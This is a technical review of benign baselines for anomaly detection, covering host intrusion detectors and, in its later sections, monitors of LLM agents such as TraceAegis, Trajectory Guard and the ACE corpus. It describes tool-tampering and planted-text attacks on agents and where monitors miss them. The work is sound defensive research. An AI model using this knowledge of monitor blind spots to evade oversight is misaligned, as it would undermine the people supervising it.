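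rₖ = Σₜ₌₁ⁿ⁻ᵏ (xₜ − x̄)(xₜ₊ₖ − x̄) / Σₜ₌₁ⁿ (xₜ − x̄)²

Suppose a script starts a browser every ten minutes for a day. We can count the starts in each minute and calculate the correlation, r, between this series and a delayed copy of itself. With a delay of ten minutes, the peaks in the series line up with the peaks in the copy, and r is 0.99. With a delay of seven minutes, no peaks line up, and r is −0.11. If a person starts the browser just as often but at irregular times, r stays near zero at every delay.

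Liu, Inam and colleagues applied the idea to small neighbourhoods of the provenance graph, such as a process together with the files and connections it touches. They used the times at which a neighbourhood occurs in the training data to identify process behaviour that recurs at predictable intervals in the test data. They examined the Transparent Computing, OpTC, ATLAS and ATLASv2 datasets, and concluded that synthetic background activity makes detectors appear much better at not flagging benign activity.

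However, autocorrelation does not prove that activity is scripted, because computers with real users also check for updates and fetch mail on a schedule. A developer can also defeat the measure by randomising a script's timing without adding any new behaviour.

### Novelty

Xiao and colleagues measured a quantity closer to the cause of false alarms. For each process, they calculated the share of log entries that were unknown, meaning they did not match anything in the training data. If a mail program writes ten entries in the test period and three are unknown, its unknown share is 30%.

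In the scripted 2018 Transparent Computing data, over 96% of processes had an unknown share below 20%, compared with only about 65% on a real host. About 20% of the real host's processes were entirely unknown, so the training data could not have prepared a monitor for any of their entries.

This large gap matters directly for detectors that flag all previously unseen activity, such as the allowlist that Guerra and colleagues tested. However, the percentages count processes rather than log entries, so a process that wrote five entries counts as much as one that wrote five million. The number of false alarms could therefore be much smaller or larger than these figures suggest. The real data also come from a single host. Xiao and colleagues attribute its unfamiliar activity to users changing their behaviour over time, and a longer or more recent training period might have covered some of it.

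The two measures can disagree, as four invented cases show.

| Source of activity | Autocorrelation | Unknown share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Script that opens the same web page every ten minutes | High | Low |
| Simulator that opens one of twenty pages at random times | Low | Low |
| Person researching a new subject | Low | High |
| Update program that fetches a new file every hour | High | High |

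The simulator would pass a test of its timing, but its low unknown share would show that its activity is as narrow as the script's. The update program is regular even though it runs on real machines. Anyone assessing a benign baseline therefore needs both measures, and should apply them separately to background services and user activity where the logs allow it.

Neither measure indicates how many attacks a monitor will miss. To help assess this, Liu, Inam and colleagues also measure how conspicuous the attacks are. They calculate what share of the attack behaviour also occurs as benign neighbourhoods in the training data, and what share is entirely new. When little of it overlaps, the dataset makes detection easy. This can happen without anyone designing an easy attack. In OpTC, the attackers' shell commands were typical of attacks, but the simulated users never did anything similar.

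### Resemblance to people

A more ambitious approach is to train a classifier to recognise human activity. *PHASE* (Lamp, Hiser and colleagues, 2025) did this with connection logs from a university network, which list the timing, duration, ports and size of each connection but not its contents. The researchers divided each device's day into 1,440 one-minute steps and trained a neural network to label the day human or non-human. A panel of five people who knew the network provided the correct labels by sorting its devices into those that people operate, such as laptops, and automated ones, such as thermostats. The classifier was over 90% accurate.

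Lamp and colleagues then used it to examine the MITRE Caldera Human Plugin, a simulated user that several large research projects have relied on. They found consistent differences between its activity and that of real people. They traced some of these differences with a method that estimates how much each feature contributes to the classifier's answer, and changed the simulator's settings to make its activity look more human.

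This shows that a widely used simulator leaves recognisable traces even when an observer cannot see the content of its connections. But the classifier learned to separate laptops from thermostats, which is easier than separating a person from a program that imitates one. A simulated user's traffic could resemble a laptop's even if the user kept visiting the same twenty websites. The 90% accuracy is also hard to interpret, because human activity is a minority of traffic on such networks and a classifier can gain accuracy by favouring the more common answer.

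If developers use such a classifier both to improve a simulator and to evaluate the result, a better score may mean only that they have removed the features the classifier happened to use. An anomaly monitor may respond to different features. Testing the monitor itself on real benign activity would be more convincing than a high score for human likeness.

### What the scripts leave out

Most developers of user simulators include only valid and compliant behaviour, according to *Benign User Activities that Trigger False Positives in Intrusion Detection Systems* (2025). Real users break rules, act erratically and do things that look suspicious but are harmless. The paper lists 17 kinds of benign activity that commonly set off false alarms. It also reports how 62 experts rated their importance and frequency, the intent behind them, who performs them and when they deserve attention.

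A simulator that follows the rules therefore omits the activity most likely to cause alarms. Without that activity, the benign baseline loses its highest anomaly scores, which determine the alarm threshold. Omitting the same amount of activity at random would do less harm, because most of the missing events would resemble those that remain.

Scripts also omit innocent activity. The people at MIT who printed through a symbolic link broke no rule, and programmers who type shell commands are doing their jobs. The misspelled web requests that Mahoney and Chan found came from software faults that users may never have noticed. A developer who added only careless or disobedient acts to a simulator would still miss all of this activity.

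A standard list can help developers remember what to include, but it cannot supply a realistic baseline. The experts disagreed with one another, and their answers suggest that the behaviour behind false alarms varies considerably between organisations. A simulator also needs actual rates from logs, and the experts gave only opinions about frequency. The rates matter because a threshold set to allow a fixed share of false alarms depends on how often each odd event occurs. The threshold would be too low if the simulator performed the 17 activities too rarely, and too high if it performed them too often.

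## Whether scripted baselines explain why host detectors fail on real machines

Cheng and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.993 for Kairos on OpTC's simulated office computers. Xiao and colleagues later ran Kairos on a real user's Windows computer from which an intruder was stealing data, and the AUC was 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the original Kairos scored stretches of time rather than single nodes. But three of the other four detectors Xiao and colleagues tried on that computer also performed close to guessing, with AUCs between 0.42 and 0.54.

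Scripted activity could contribute to this gap by making a detector look better in tests than it is, and by making it work worse in use if its baseline was scripted. There is good evidence that scripts flatter detectors in tests, but the evidence that scripted baselines harm them in use is thinner and comes mainly from one experiment.

### Scripted tests and flattering scores

Liu, Inam and colleagues also ran four detectors (R-CAID, Flash, Kairos and a graph neural network they call GNN) on the DARPA and ATLAS datasets they had checked for regularity. Synthetic background activity greatly inflated all four detectors' true negative rates (one minus the false positive rate), and conspicuous attacks inflated their true positive rates.

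A change in background activity can lower a detector's true negative rate even when the detector stays the same. In an invented example, a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of activity that repeats on a schedule and 10% of activity that does not. In a test with 9,000 scheduled items and 1,000 irregular ones, it raises 109 false alarms, a true negative rate of 98.9%. On a computer where the two kinds are equally common, it raises 505 false alarms per 10,000 items, and its true negative rate drops to 95%.

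Liu, Inam and colleagues found both effects in every detector they tried, so a weakness in one design can't explain them. In a 2025 dissertation, *Designing practical security systems via information flow analysis of log data*, Liu uses the comparison of benign and attack activity to explain why intrusion detection is still unsolved despite excellent evaluation results.

Some of the people who build these detectors agree. Bilot and Pasquier (2025), in *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, repeat the finding and ask whether the DARPA datasets are realistic benchmarks at all. They had a reason of their own to wonder. Their team had built Velox, a small network that predicts each event from the names of the files, commands and addresses involved, without modelling the wider graph. It detected attacks on the DARPA datasets as well as their much more complex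 Orthrus, which they had not expected. (Moon and colleagues later found a bug that also gave Velox some information about the graph, so the names may not have done all the work.)

Guerra and colleagues found one reason why names might be enough. In Cadets, one of the Transparent Computing recordings, nearly 225,000 processes used only 130 different command strings, and most of those processes ran a few simple commands such as "sleep" and "top". A detector can learn nearly all of these strings before the test begins, but few office computers would have such a limited set.

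### Replacing a real computer's baseline

Testing whether a poor baseline harms a detector requires changing only the baseline and keeping the computer, the attack and the test activity the same. Xiao and colleagues did this on the computer with the data thief. They trained five detectors on four days of that computer's logs and tested them on another day. They then retrained the detectors on logs from a sandbox, an isolated test machine, and repeated the test.

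The five detectors use different signals. Magic compares the types of events and objects around a node with those around benign nodes, and doesn't use names. Flash predicts each node's type. Orthrus and Kairos learn to predict the events that connect nodes. Nodlink scores whole processes and gives heavy weight to text such as command lines. Xiao and colleagues used the released settings and default thresholds, and averaged the results over ten runs.

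| Detector | False positive rate, own logs | False positive rate, sandbox logs | True positive rate, own logs | True positive rate, sandbox logs | AUC, own logs | AUC, sandbox logs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Magic | 35% | 78% | 19% | 78% | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Flash | 30% | 39% | 25% | 26% | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Kairos | 26% | 95% | 13% | 100% | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Nodlink | 13% | 75% | 95% | 73% | 0.94 | 0.55 |
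| Orthrus | 0.08% | 0.03% | 0% | 0% | 0.54 | 0.67 |

The sandbox baseline raised the false positive rate of four detectors and at least doubled it for three of them. Kairos also went from catching an eighth of the malicious nodes to all of them, but only by flagging nearly everything on the computer. Magic flagged malicious and benign nodes at the same rate, 78%, so it did no better than chance at telling them apart.

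Nodlink shows most clearly that a bad baseline can ruin a detector, because it was the only one of the five that worked on this computer when trained on the host's own logs. It caught 95% of the malicious processes, and about one alarm in 136 was correct, which is poor precision but still narrows the search. When it was trained on the sandbox logs instead, about one alarm in a thousand was correct and the AUC fell almost to the level of guessing.

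AUC fell for only two of the five detectors, Nodlink and Flash. This is only weak evidence that the baseline doesn't affect ranking, because the other three already ranked little better than chance. The attack also had only 16 malicious nodes (12 processes for Nodlink). With so few, an AUC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.07 even if the nodes are independent, which nodes from one attack are not. The small changes for Magic, Flash and Kairos could therefore easily be chance, but Nodlink's drop of 0.38 is much less likely to be.

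Orthrus raised few, if any, alarms throughout and missed the attack both times. Its design probably explains the low count. Bilot and Pasquier report that Orthrus first flags nodes that score above everything in its validation data, then splits them into two clusters by score and reports only the higher-scoring cluster. If a bad baseline pushes thousands of benign nodes over the threshold, most of them may still fall in the lower cluster and go unreported. A low number of alarms from such a detector therefore doesn't show that its baseline fits.

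The experiment also gives a rough estimate of how many false alarms the baseline explains. Going back to the host's own logs would remove about five-sixths of Nodlink's false alarms, but only a quarter of Flash's. The remaining false positive rates, 13% to 35% for the four noisier detectors, would still be too high for use in an office.

### What else changed with the baseline

The sandbox logs were an unusual kind of scripted activity. According to Xiao and colleagues, they contained only benign activity from system initialization, the work a computer does as it starts up. No real or simulated user was reading email or editing documents. The experiment therefore compares a real user's activity with almost no user activity. A good user simulator might have produced far fewer false alarms than the sandbox did, but we can't estimate how many fewer from this result.

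The sandbox was also a different machine, with its own files, programs and addresses, so perhaps a baseline from any other machine would have harmed detection as much. Xiao and colleagues partly checked this by also swapping the baselines in the other direction. They attacked the Windows sandbox with malware that installed a backdoor, and compared detectors trained on the sandbox's own logs with detectors trained on logs from a real user's computer, which they had confirmed was free of attacks.

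| Detector | False positive rate, sandbox logs | False positive rate, real user's logs | True positive rate, sandbox logs | True positive rate, real user's logs | AUC, sandbox logs | AUC, real user's logs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Magic | 45% | 55% | 73% | 47% | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Flash | 4.8% | 83% | 26% | 36% | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Kairos | 12% | 4.1% | 95% | 38% | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| Nodlink | 36% | 19% | 81% | 65% | 0.78 | 0.81 |
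| Orthrus | 0.01% | 0.05% | 2.3% | 4.4% | 0.97 | 0.84 |

When the detectors were trained on a real user's activity and tested in a sandbox, false alarms fell for Kairos and Nodlink, so a change of machine is not always enough to raise them. These were also the two detectors that the sandbox baseline harmed most on the real computer, probably more because it contained so little activity than because it came from another machine. Flash's false positive rate rose by 78 points when it was trained on a real user and tested in a sandbox, compared with 10 points in the other direction, which suggests that it is mostly sensitive to the change of machine. Magic got worse in both directions, but more so with the sandbox baseline.

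The same table shows that training on real data can make detection worse. Training on logs from a real user's computer lowered the detection rate of three of the five detectors, and average AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.60. Xiao and colleagues explain that the user's logs contained more network connections and file downloads, which the attacker also made, so the attack looked less unusual. It's unclear how much of this loss would remain if the user's logs came from the machine under attack.

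Detectors did even worse when they were trained on a Linux sandbox and tested on the Windows one. Their average AUC was 0.49, and Magic flagged 99% of benign nodes. Neither sandbox had a real user, so a mismatch can make detectors fail badly even without a difference between scripted and human activity. Training on Windows, however, improved the ranking on Linux for four of the five detectors. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the Windows logs being more balanced and diverse. I would treat that explanation with caution, but it fits the results for Kairos and Nodlink, which also raised fewer false alarms with a richer baseline from elsewhere.

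The real computer's logs were also flawed, because the intruder had got in before anyone installed a detector and the four days of training data included the theft. A detector trained on an attack can learn to treat it as normal, which may partly explain why Magic, Flash and Kairos caught so little. But contamination can't explain why false alarms rose when clean sandbox logs replaced the contaminated ones, and detectors trained on the clean logs still couldn't tell the intruder from the user. Nodlink caught 95% of the malicious processes despite the contamination, because the intruder's activity was a small minority of its training data.

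### Attacks that are hard to see

Real attackers may simply be stealthier than those in the benchmarks. Xiao and colleagues studied a second real attack, in which the attackers broke into more than 2,000 cloud servers to mine cryptocurrency. They got into PostgreSQL databases through weak passwords and used a database feature to run commands. They downloaded their mining software over Tor, a network that conceals where traffic comes from, and disguised it as one of the database's own programs. They also encoded their commands so that the text didn't reveal what they did.

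The researchers picked one of these servers at random, trained the detectors on its logs from the four days before the attack, and tested them on the attack's first day. Nodlink reached an AUC of 0.92 because encoded commands were rare on the server and stood out. The other four detectors had AUCs between 0.39 and 0.64. Scripted activity cannot explain those low scores, since the baseline was real, recent and from the same server.

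The Linux sandbox result supports the same conclusion. The baseline and test data came from one machine with no real user, much as in a benchmark, yet the average AUC was still only 0.51, compared with 0.87 for the Windows sandbox. Xiao and colleagues suggest this was because the attacker on Linux did little beyond installing a backdoor and contacting a control server a few times, and because the logs consisted mostly of processes starting and stopping, which gave the detectors little to learn from.

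They also tried to measure how visible an attack is to Magic. For each node, they counted the types of objects and events within two steps of it in the provenance graph, and then calculated how far those counts lay from the counts for nodes in the training data. The distance between two nodes is

d(v, v′) = √Σᵢ(cᵢ − c′ᵢ)²

where cᵢ and c′ᵢ are the numbers of times that the i-th type of connection occurs around each node. If a process has three file reads and five network connections nearby, and a process in the baseline has three reads and one connection, the distance is 4. Xiao and colleagues then divided the distance for malicious nodes by the distance for benign ones. Across the DARPA data and their own datasets, a higher ratio went with a higher true positive rate relative to the false positive rate. The correlation was 0.71 (p = 0.02), although they had to leave out one outlier to get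 it.

Two different problems lower the ratio. A stealthy attack reduces the distance in the numerator, while a mismatched baseline increases the distance in the denominator because ordinary activity also looks strange. A poor AUC on a real machine doesn't by itself show which problem occurred. The false positive rate helps to separate them, since a stealthier attack shouldn't make a detector raise more alarms about harmless activity.

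### Scores that were never that good

Part of the apparent failure on real machines may be a correction of earlier scores. Moon and colleagues examined the released code of nine detectors and found that four of them, including Orthrus and Magic, had used the labels of the test attacks to choose a version of the model or a threshold. No one can do that before an attack has happened. When Moon and colleagues took the final version of each trained model instead, Orthrus's score on the Cadets data fell from 0.53 to 0.28. (The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of attacks found with the precision at which the detector finds them.)

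Generous scoring rules sometimes had a larger effect. ThreaTrace, another detector, raised 994 alarms on Cadets, and only seven were on nodes labelled malicious. Its reported precision was still 94%, because the scoring rule also credited detections within two steps of a malicious node. When Guerra and colleagues set every threshold using only benign data, Magic detected essentially no malicious processes in any of four DARPA datasets, even though its AUC on one of them was 0.997. Some detectors therefore fail even on scripted activity when the test resembles deployment.

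Small choices in preparing the data also affect how well a detector performs. A provenance graph needs a rule for deciding when two log entries refer to the same thing, for example whether connections to one address through different ports count as one node or several. Xiao and colleagues varied such rules on the Windows sandbox, and Magic's AUC ranged from 0.53 to 0.81. That 0.28 spread is larger than the 0.20 drop when they trained Magic on a real user's computer.

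The detectors did similarly badly on the 2026 dataset that mixes activity from human volunteers and a computer-using agent. Cai and colleagues ran eight of them on two attacks, again with default settings. In the first test, ThreaTrace raised 88,235 false alarms and Flash raised 55,080, while Kairos, R-CAID and Velox raised no alarms and so missed the attack. Cai and colleagues blame the default settings and the thin coverage of benign behaviour in the training data.

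Thin coverage is a plausible cause of the false alarms, but it can't be the only one. The two tests used the same benign recordings and differed only in the attack, yet Flash's false alarms fell from 55,080 in the first test to 5,632 in the second, and Magic's from 24,843 to 2,074. The attacks, or the way the detectors handled them, must account for this tenfold difference. One possible reason is that Cai and colleagues labelled a node as malicious only if it took part directly in the attack, so an alarm about a harmless file that the attacker had disturbed would count as false.

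### When the baseline is real and still fails

The clearest evidence that scripts are not the sole cause comes from a computer that was not under attack. Xiao and colleagues chose a Windows machine on which new file names, command lines and addresses appeared every day. They trained the detectors on its logs from 27 November and ran them for the following week, so the baseline came from the same user and machine and was at most days old. Orthrus had a false positive rate below 1% and Kairos below 12%, but Magic, Flash and Nodlink all exceeded 23%.

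They sorted the false alarms into three groups by cause:

| Cause | What happened | Example or detector affected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse activity | The activity was in the baseline but was rare there | A Windows service process ran over 2,000 scripts that collect hardware information |
| Unknown activity | The activity was not in the baseline | The user downloaded a large number of images during an online meeting |
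| Semantic change | The activity was familiar but its names, command lines or addresses were new | The main cause of Nodlink's false alarms |

Sparse activity made up about half of the false alarms for Magic and Flash. This weakens the case that better coverage would prevent these alarms, because the baseline already included the events and a plain allowlist would have let them through. A neural network may still predict an activity badly if it has seen it only a few times, so a developer would need enough examples of each rare activity as well as a complete list.

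The other two causes are closer to ordinary baseline mismatch. Drift, the gradual change in what a user does, probably produced some of the false positives. But the baseline covered only one day, so the detector couldn't distinguish a user who had always done these things on Fridays from one who had just started. Xiao and colleagues also picked this machine because its activity kept changing, so its false positive rates aren't typical of office computers.

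In their 2010 paper on network intrusion detection, *Outside the Closed World*, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson gave a general explanation for failures like this. They argued that machine learning is much better at recognising things similar to its examples than at finding things unlike them. A spam filter learns from examples of both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector usually has only normal examples, which would have to cover nearly all normal activity. Network traffic is too varied for that. Even on a single network, the volume of traffic, the length of connections and the mix of applications can change unpredictably from one hour to the next. An analyst has to spend time on each false alarm, so a detector must raise very few to be useful.

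On this account, scripts make poor detectors look good, and replacing the scripts with a recording of real users improves the detectors only to a limited extent. The results from Xiao and colleagues fit this fairly well. With a real baseline, Nodlink's false positive rate on the thief's victim fell from 75% to 13%, which is a big improvement, but 13% is still far too high.

There is some evidence against this explanation. Guerra and colleagues ran their allowlist of program names and paths on ATLASv2, the recording of two researchers at work. It flagged 0.30% of benign processes on one machine and 0.14% on the other, compared with 0.03% to 0.24% on the four scripted DARPA datasets. So this very simple detector kept a low false-alarm rate on human activity when the baseline came from the same people in the same week. The sample is tiny, though, and even 0.30% meant about 23 false alarms on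 a machine with some 7,500 benign processes.

ATLAS and ATLASv2 could also support a more direct test of the scripted baseline than any reported here. Because the attacks are the same in both datasets, a researcher could train one version of a detector on the scripted background activity and another on the human activity, then test both on the human activity. The test could use only the kinds of log that both datasets contain, but it would at least compare a simulated user with a real one, whereas the sandbox experiment had no user.

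### Grouping the false alarms

Since some harmless activity will always be new, Xiao and colleagues tried to recognise false alarms after a detector has raised them. Their method relies on the fact that harmless surprises often come in bulk, like the 2,000 hardware scripts. It describes each process by the files, connections and other processes it deals with, and gives each of these objects a weight:

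weight = f × log(N / n)

Here f is how often the process interacts with the object, N is the total number of processes, and n is the number of processes that interact with the same object. If there are 10,000 processes, a system file that all of them use gets a weight of zero, because log(1) is zero. A script that only ten processes use, and that this process has read three times, gets a weight of 3 × log(1,000), or about 21 with natural logarithms. Two processes with similar weights are probably doing the same unusual thing.

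The Louvain method, a standard clustering algorithm, then sorts the processes into communities with similar behaviour. Every process in a community of more than 20 counts as a false alarm. This reduced Nodlink's false positive rate from about 25% to about 10%. There were also about a third as many communities as false alarms, so examining one process from each community would cut an analyst's work by about two-thirds.

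These figures measure false alarms, but the effect on missed attacks could also be serious, because some attacks produce many repeated alarms too. On the server with the mining software, Nodlink raised 27,329 correct alarms involving only 112 distinct entities, because the same malicious programs ran repeatedly. That averages 244 alarms per entity, far above the limit of 20. If the algorithm put those processes into large communities, the rule would discard the attack as harmless. An analyst who checked one alarm from every community would still find it.

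## What benign data agent monitors learn from

Like Forrest and colleagues with sendmail, developers of agent monitors need a record of harmless activity, often before many people have used the system. Most have given an agent a list of tasks and recorded what it did. The user in such a recording is scripted, but a language model still chooses each of the agent's steps, so one task can produce different tool calls on different runs.

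### Learning from harmless sessions alone

A strict anomaly monitor learns only from benign activity. One example is TraceAegis, which Liu and colleagues built on the order of tool calls. It uses a gateway's log of each tool's inputs, outputs and place in the sequence. It first sorts the tools into levels. In their clinic agent, one tool looks up symptom keywords, the next recommends departments, and others fetch a checklist for each department. If some sessions fetch the orthopaedics checklist before the psychiatry checklist and others do the reverse, TraceAegis puts both checklist tools on the same level and accepts either order. It then divides each session into short sequences that follow the levels in order, such as keyword lookup, department recommendation and orthopaedics checklist.

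A language model writes a rule that summarises the contents of similar units. If knee pain led to orthopaedics in one session and arm pain did in another, the rule accepts both symptoms. A new session triggers an alarm if it contains an unfamiliar unit, or if a language model decides that a familiar unit breaks its rule. The result is yes or no, so operators have no threshold to raise when there are too many false alarms.

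The prompt for writing the rules tells the model to keep conditions that appear in most examples and remove outliers. This could recreate the problem of sparse activity in host detectors. A rare but harmless reason for visiting a department could appear in the baseline but not in the rule.

To collect the baseline, Liu and colleagues wrote symptom descriptions for the clinic agent and purchase requests for a procurement agent, then recorded 1,300 benign sessions with each. The clinic sessions averaged 4.7 tool calls and the procurement sessions averaged 9. They also made 300 abnormal sessions per agent. Half followed an unfamiliar sequence, and half followed a familiar one that made no sense, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry.

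The reported precision, recall and accuracy imply that each test used 300 benign sessions and that the false positive rate ranged from 1% to 36%, depending on the agent and the language model. With GPT-OSS-120B, TraceAegis caught 97% of the clinic's abnormal sessions and flagged about 8% of the benign ones. Without the learned rules, the same model acting as a judge caught 78% and flagged 2%. With DeepSeek-V3, the rules raised detection from 78% to 96% and reduced false positives from about 5% to 3%. These false positive rates apply only to further tasks by the same writers.

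Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis on a technology company's agent for finding software vulnerabilities. The company's red team, employees who act as attackers, altered the agent's sequence of steps in an authorised sandbox, and TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 alterations. This is useful evidence about missed attacks on an agent in production, though this agent follows a largely fixed five-stage workflow. The test gives no false positive rate for the agent's ordinary work.

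Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, trained a neural network on 5,752 harmless sequences of agent steps. The network turns the user's task into one list of numbers and the steps into another. Training brings the two lists closer together when the steps belong to the task, and pushes them apart when the steps come from a different task. The network also learns to reconstruct the steps. Training minimises

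L = L_match + 0.5 × L_reconstruction

where L_match is the penalty for a poor fit between task and steps, and L_reconstruction is the error in rebuilding the sequence. A session can therefore look anomalous because its steps don't suit the task or because they don't fit together.

The harmless sequences came from two research collections: Galileo's agent leaderboard, which tests agents on tasks in fields such as banking and telecoms, and AgentAlign, a safety dataset with a category of harmless tasks. The network trained only on harmless sequences, as strict anomaly detection requires, but Advani also used corrupted sequences to help choose the alarm threshold. GPT-5 made these by inserting wrong steps into harmless sequences.

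The monitor was tested on 1,000 new harmless sequences and 836 corrupted ones. It caught 91% of the corrupted sequences with 94% precision, which implies a false positive rate of about 5%. If one session in 1,000 were anomalous and the error rates stayed the same, precision would be about 2%.

Advani also tested the monitor on two outside collections, where it caught 86% of 3,802 attacks and 92% of 184 failures. Neither test included harmless sessions, as *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) also notes. A monitor that flagged everything in an unfamiliar format would have scored 100%, so these results don't show whether the monitor recognised attacks or reacted to a new source.

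One result already suggests that mismatch would cause false alarms. The network compresses every sequence into 128 numbers, regardless of length. Advani found that it reconstructs long valid sequences less well and that precision fell on sequences of more than ten steps. The coding sessions that Richards and colleagues collected from GitHub averaged about 46 tool calls.

### Learning from attacks as well

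Many systems described as anomaly detectors are supervised classifiers, which learn from labelled examples of both normal and abnormal sessions. *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model as a detector on 90% of a dataset that pairs 31,742 normal sessions with a damaged copy of each, and tested it on the other 10%. The normal sessions came from AgentBank, a collection of model solutions to tasks in mathematics, programming, web navigation and other fields. To make the damaged copies, another language model inserted an error, a needless detour or a failure to stop into each solution, then continued the session from there. The trained detector labels a session normal or anomalous and identifies the first faulty step.

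The normal sessions are unusually tidy. Before making the damaged copies, Liu, Zhang and colleagues removed about 8% of the original solutions because a language model found their reasoning unsound. They also defined loops and redundant steps as anomalies. These choices suit the tool's main purpose, which is to help agents recover from mistakes. But if it were used as a security monitor, it would probably raise alarms about agents that reach a harmless result clumsily.

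TrajAD did perform almost as well on one kind of task that it had not trained on. When the researchers left all tasks in which an agent acts in a simulated physical environment out of training and then tested on them, its F1 score (which balances precision against the share of anomalies caught) was 83.1%, compared with 83.8% when training included them. But this test changed only the tasks. The normal sessions still came from AgentBank, and the researchers still produced the anomalies by the same process.

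*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* found that new tasks had a much larger effect. Its classifiers also learn from both harmless and attacked sessions. They represent each session by its tool calls and a language model's numerical summaries of the arguments and responses. The main dataset, RAS-Eval, has 605 harmless sessions in which eight language models attempted 80 set tasks.

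One neural network had an AUC of 0.992 when the same tasks could appear in training and testing, but 0.891 when the test used only new tasks. A version given tool names and response sizes, but not the contents of responses, fell from 0.898 to 0.640. It had apparently learned which tools go with which task. Both the harmless and the attacked sessions involved new tasks, so the drop in AUC does not show how much of the decline would appear as false alarms rather than missed attacks. The best classifier on new tasks, a collection of decision trees, caught 93% of attacks and flagged 7% of harmless sessions.

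The benign data can also let a classifier separate harmless sessions from attacks without learning what an attack looks like. All the RAS-Eval attacks targeted one language model, while the harmless sessions came from eight, so a classifier might partly recognise that model's style. A combined dataset added 502 hand-curated harmless sessions from ATBench and 832 from mcpbench, which supplied no attacks. AUC on the combined data reached 0.986, but the paper cautions that the classifier may be recognising which dataset a session came from, much as the Android detector recognised Google's store.

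*Content-Aware Attack Detection* also tried training a network on harmless sessions before adding labelled attacks. This gave no reliable advantage over ordinary supervised training. The result is only weak evidence against strict anomaly monitors, because the final network always learned from labels.

Other designs have similar gaps. According to *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, the evaluation of a detector called Praetor took its benign sessions from one collection and its attacks from another. The paper's own experiments include a network that takes a sequence of tool names as input and uses a single code for any tool outside its vocabulary. No training session contained such a tool, so the network was never trained on that code. An agent that acquired a new tool would trigger the code immediately.

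### ACE and the system calls of an agent

*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied host detection directly to agents. Its Agent Cross-Layer Evidence (ACE) corpus contains 4,047 sessions of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model running in Claude Code, a command-line program for coding agents. Each session ran in a fresh container, an isolated environment with its own files and processes. A tracing program recorded 15 kinds of system call made by the agent and every process it started, about 3,500 events per session. The researchers also kept the transcript and the descriptions of the available tools.

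These records can differ on what happened. Suppose someone has tampered with a tool that reports a programming project's status. It gives the right answer, but also reads a password file and sends the contents to a stranger. The transcript contains only an ordinary request and a correct reply, while the system calls include opening the password file and connecting to an outside address.

King and colleagues compared three views of each session:

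- The application view has 29 measurements of the prompt, tool descriptions, tool calls and results.
- The kernel view has 57 measurements of system calls. (The kernel is the core of the operating system, which carries out the calls.)
- The combined view has all 86.

The measurements are mostly counts and ratios, such as the number of files opened, and leave out file names. The language-model detectors received the same evidence as text.

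The 1,225 benign sessions used unmodified tools and prompts the researchers had prepared, so they count as scripted activity even though the agent chose its own actions. Half of all sessions in the corpus lasted less than nine seconds, and none could run much beyond three minutes. A laboratory server intercepted traffic to outside addresses, so the network activity also differs from that of a deployed agent.

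In another 1,358 sessions, an attack had an observable effect. In 1,002 more, the malicious tool or file was present but the agent never used it. King and colleagues counted those 1,002 sessions as negatives, along with 66 whose attacks leave no trace in either record, and excluded 396 ambiguous sessions. Only 53% of the negatives were ordinary benign sessions, so a false positive rate on ACE doesn't exactly measure how often a monitor raises false alarms about harmless work.

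#### Results by view

To test detectors on unfamiliar attacks, King and colleagues held out one of seven attack families at a time, together with benign sessions that used the same tools. These are the average AUCs for one detector of each main type:

| Detector | Application view | Kernel view | Combined view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XGBoost, a collection of decision trees | 0.703 | 0.750 | 0.850 |
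| TabPFN, a neural network for tables of data | 0.633 | 0.777 | 0.874 |
| Qwen3-80B, a prompted language model | 0.678 | 0.725 | 0.810 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with further training | 0.688 | 0.922 | 0.791 |

The combined view beat the application view for all ten detectors in the main comparison, and beat the kernel view for seven. This is good evidence that system calls add information, and the reason is clear from individual attacks. When a tool secretly copied passwords into a log, the average AUC was 0.586 for the application view and 0.976 for the kernel view. When an attacker planted misleading text in a reference document, the application view did better, at 0.906 against 0.703. (In these two comparisons, the detectors had trained on other examples of the same attacks.)

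None of the detectors in the table is a strict anomaly monitor. Even the prompted Qwen model received 14 labelled sessions as examples. Without the examples or a description of common attacks, its AUC on the combined view was 0.512, close to guessing. Adding the description raised it to 0.601, and the examples raised it to 0.810. A language-model judge that depends this much on examples can inherit the mismatch between their benign activity and that of deployed agents.

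Llama's AUC of 0.922, the highest on unfamiliar attacks, depended partly on specific network addresses and temporary file names in its text. The attacks used artificial ones. When King and colleagues hid most of these details in both training and testing, the AUC fell to 0.759. Some of the hidden details might help detect real attacks, but a real attacker would not use the same addresses and file names.

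They tested one strict anomaly monitor, a modern relative of Forrest's table: a neural network that learned to predict the next system call in benign sessions. Its average AUC was only 0.517. Much of the difficulty lay in the raw sequences, since three networks that read the same sequences but also trained on labelled attacks reached only 0.553 to 0.578. A language model trained on labelled summaries of the calls reached 0.836, so an anomaly monitor that learned from summaries of benign sessions would be a fairer test of learning from benign data alone.

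#### Typical sessions and extreme ones

King and colleagues checked whether the benign sessions were too easy to recognise by comparing seven of the kernel measurements. Typical benign and malicious sessions turned out to be almost identical, and most of the differences appeared among the most extreme sessions. Five of the measurements were:

| Count per session | Benign median | Malicious median | Benign 99th percentile | Malicious 99th percentile |
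| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calls to run a program | 7 | 7 | 63 | 23,453 |
| Calls to open a file | 633 | 674 | 7,652 | 235,186 |
| Calls to open a connection | 29 | 31 | 259 | 93,907 |
| Calls to send data | 24 | 28 | 241 | 251 |
| Different outside addresses | 11 | 11 | 40 | 41 |

ACE improves on OpTC because a detector cannot do well on ACE just by detecting that an agent ran a program. In OpTC, attackers often typed shell commands and simulated users almost never did.

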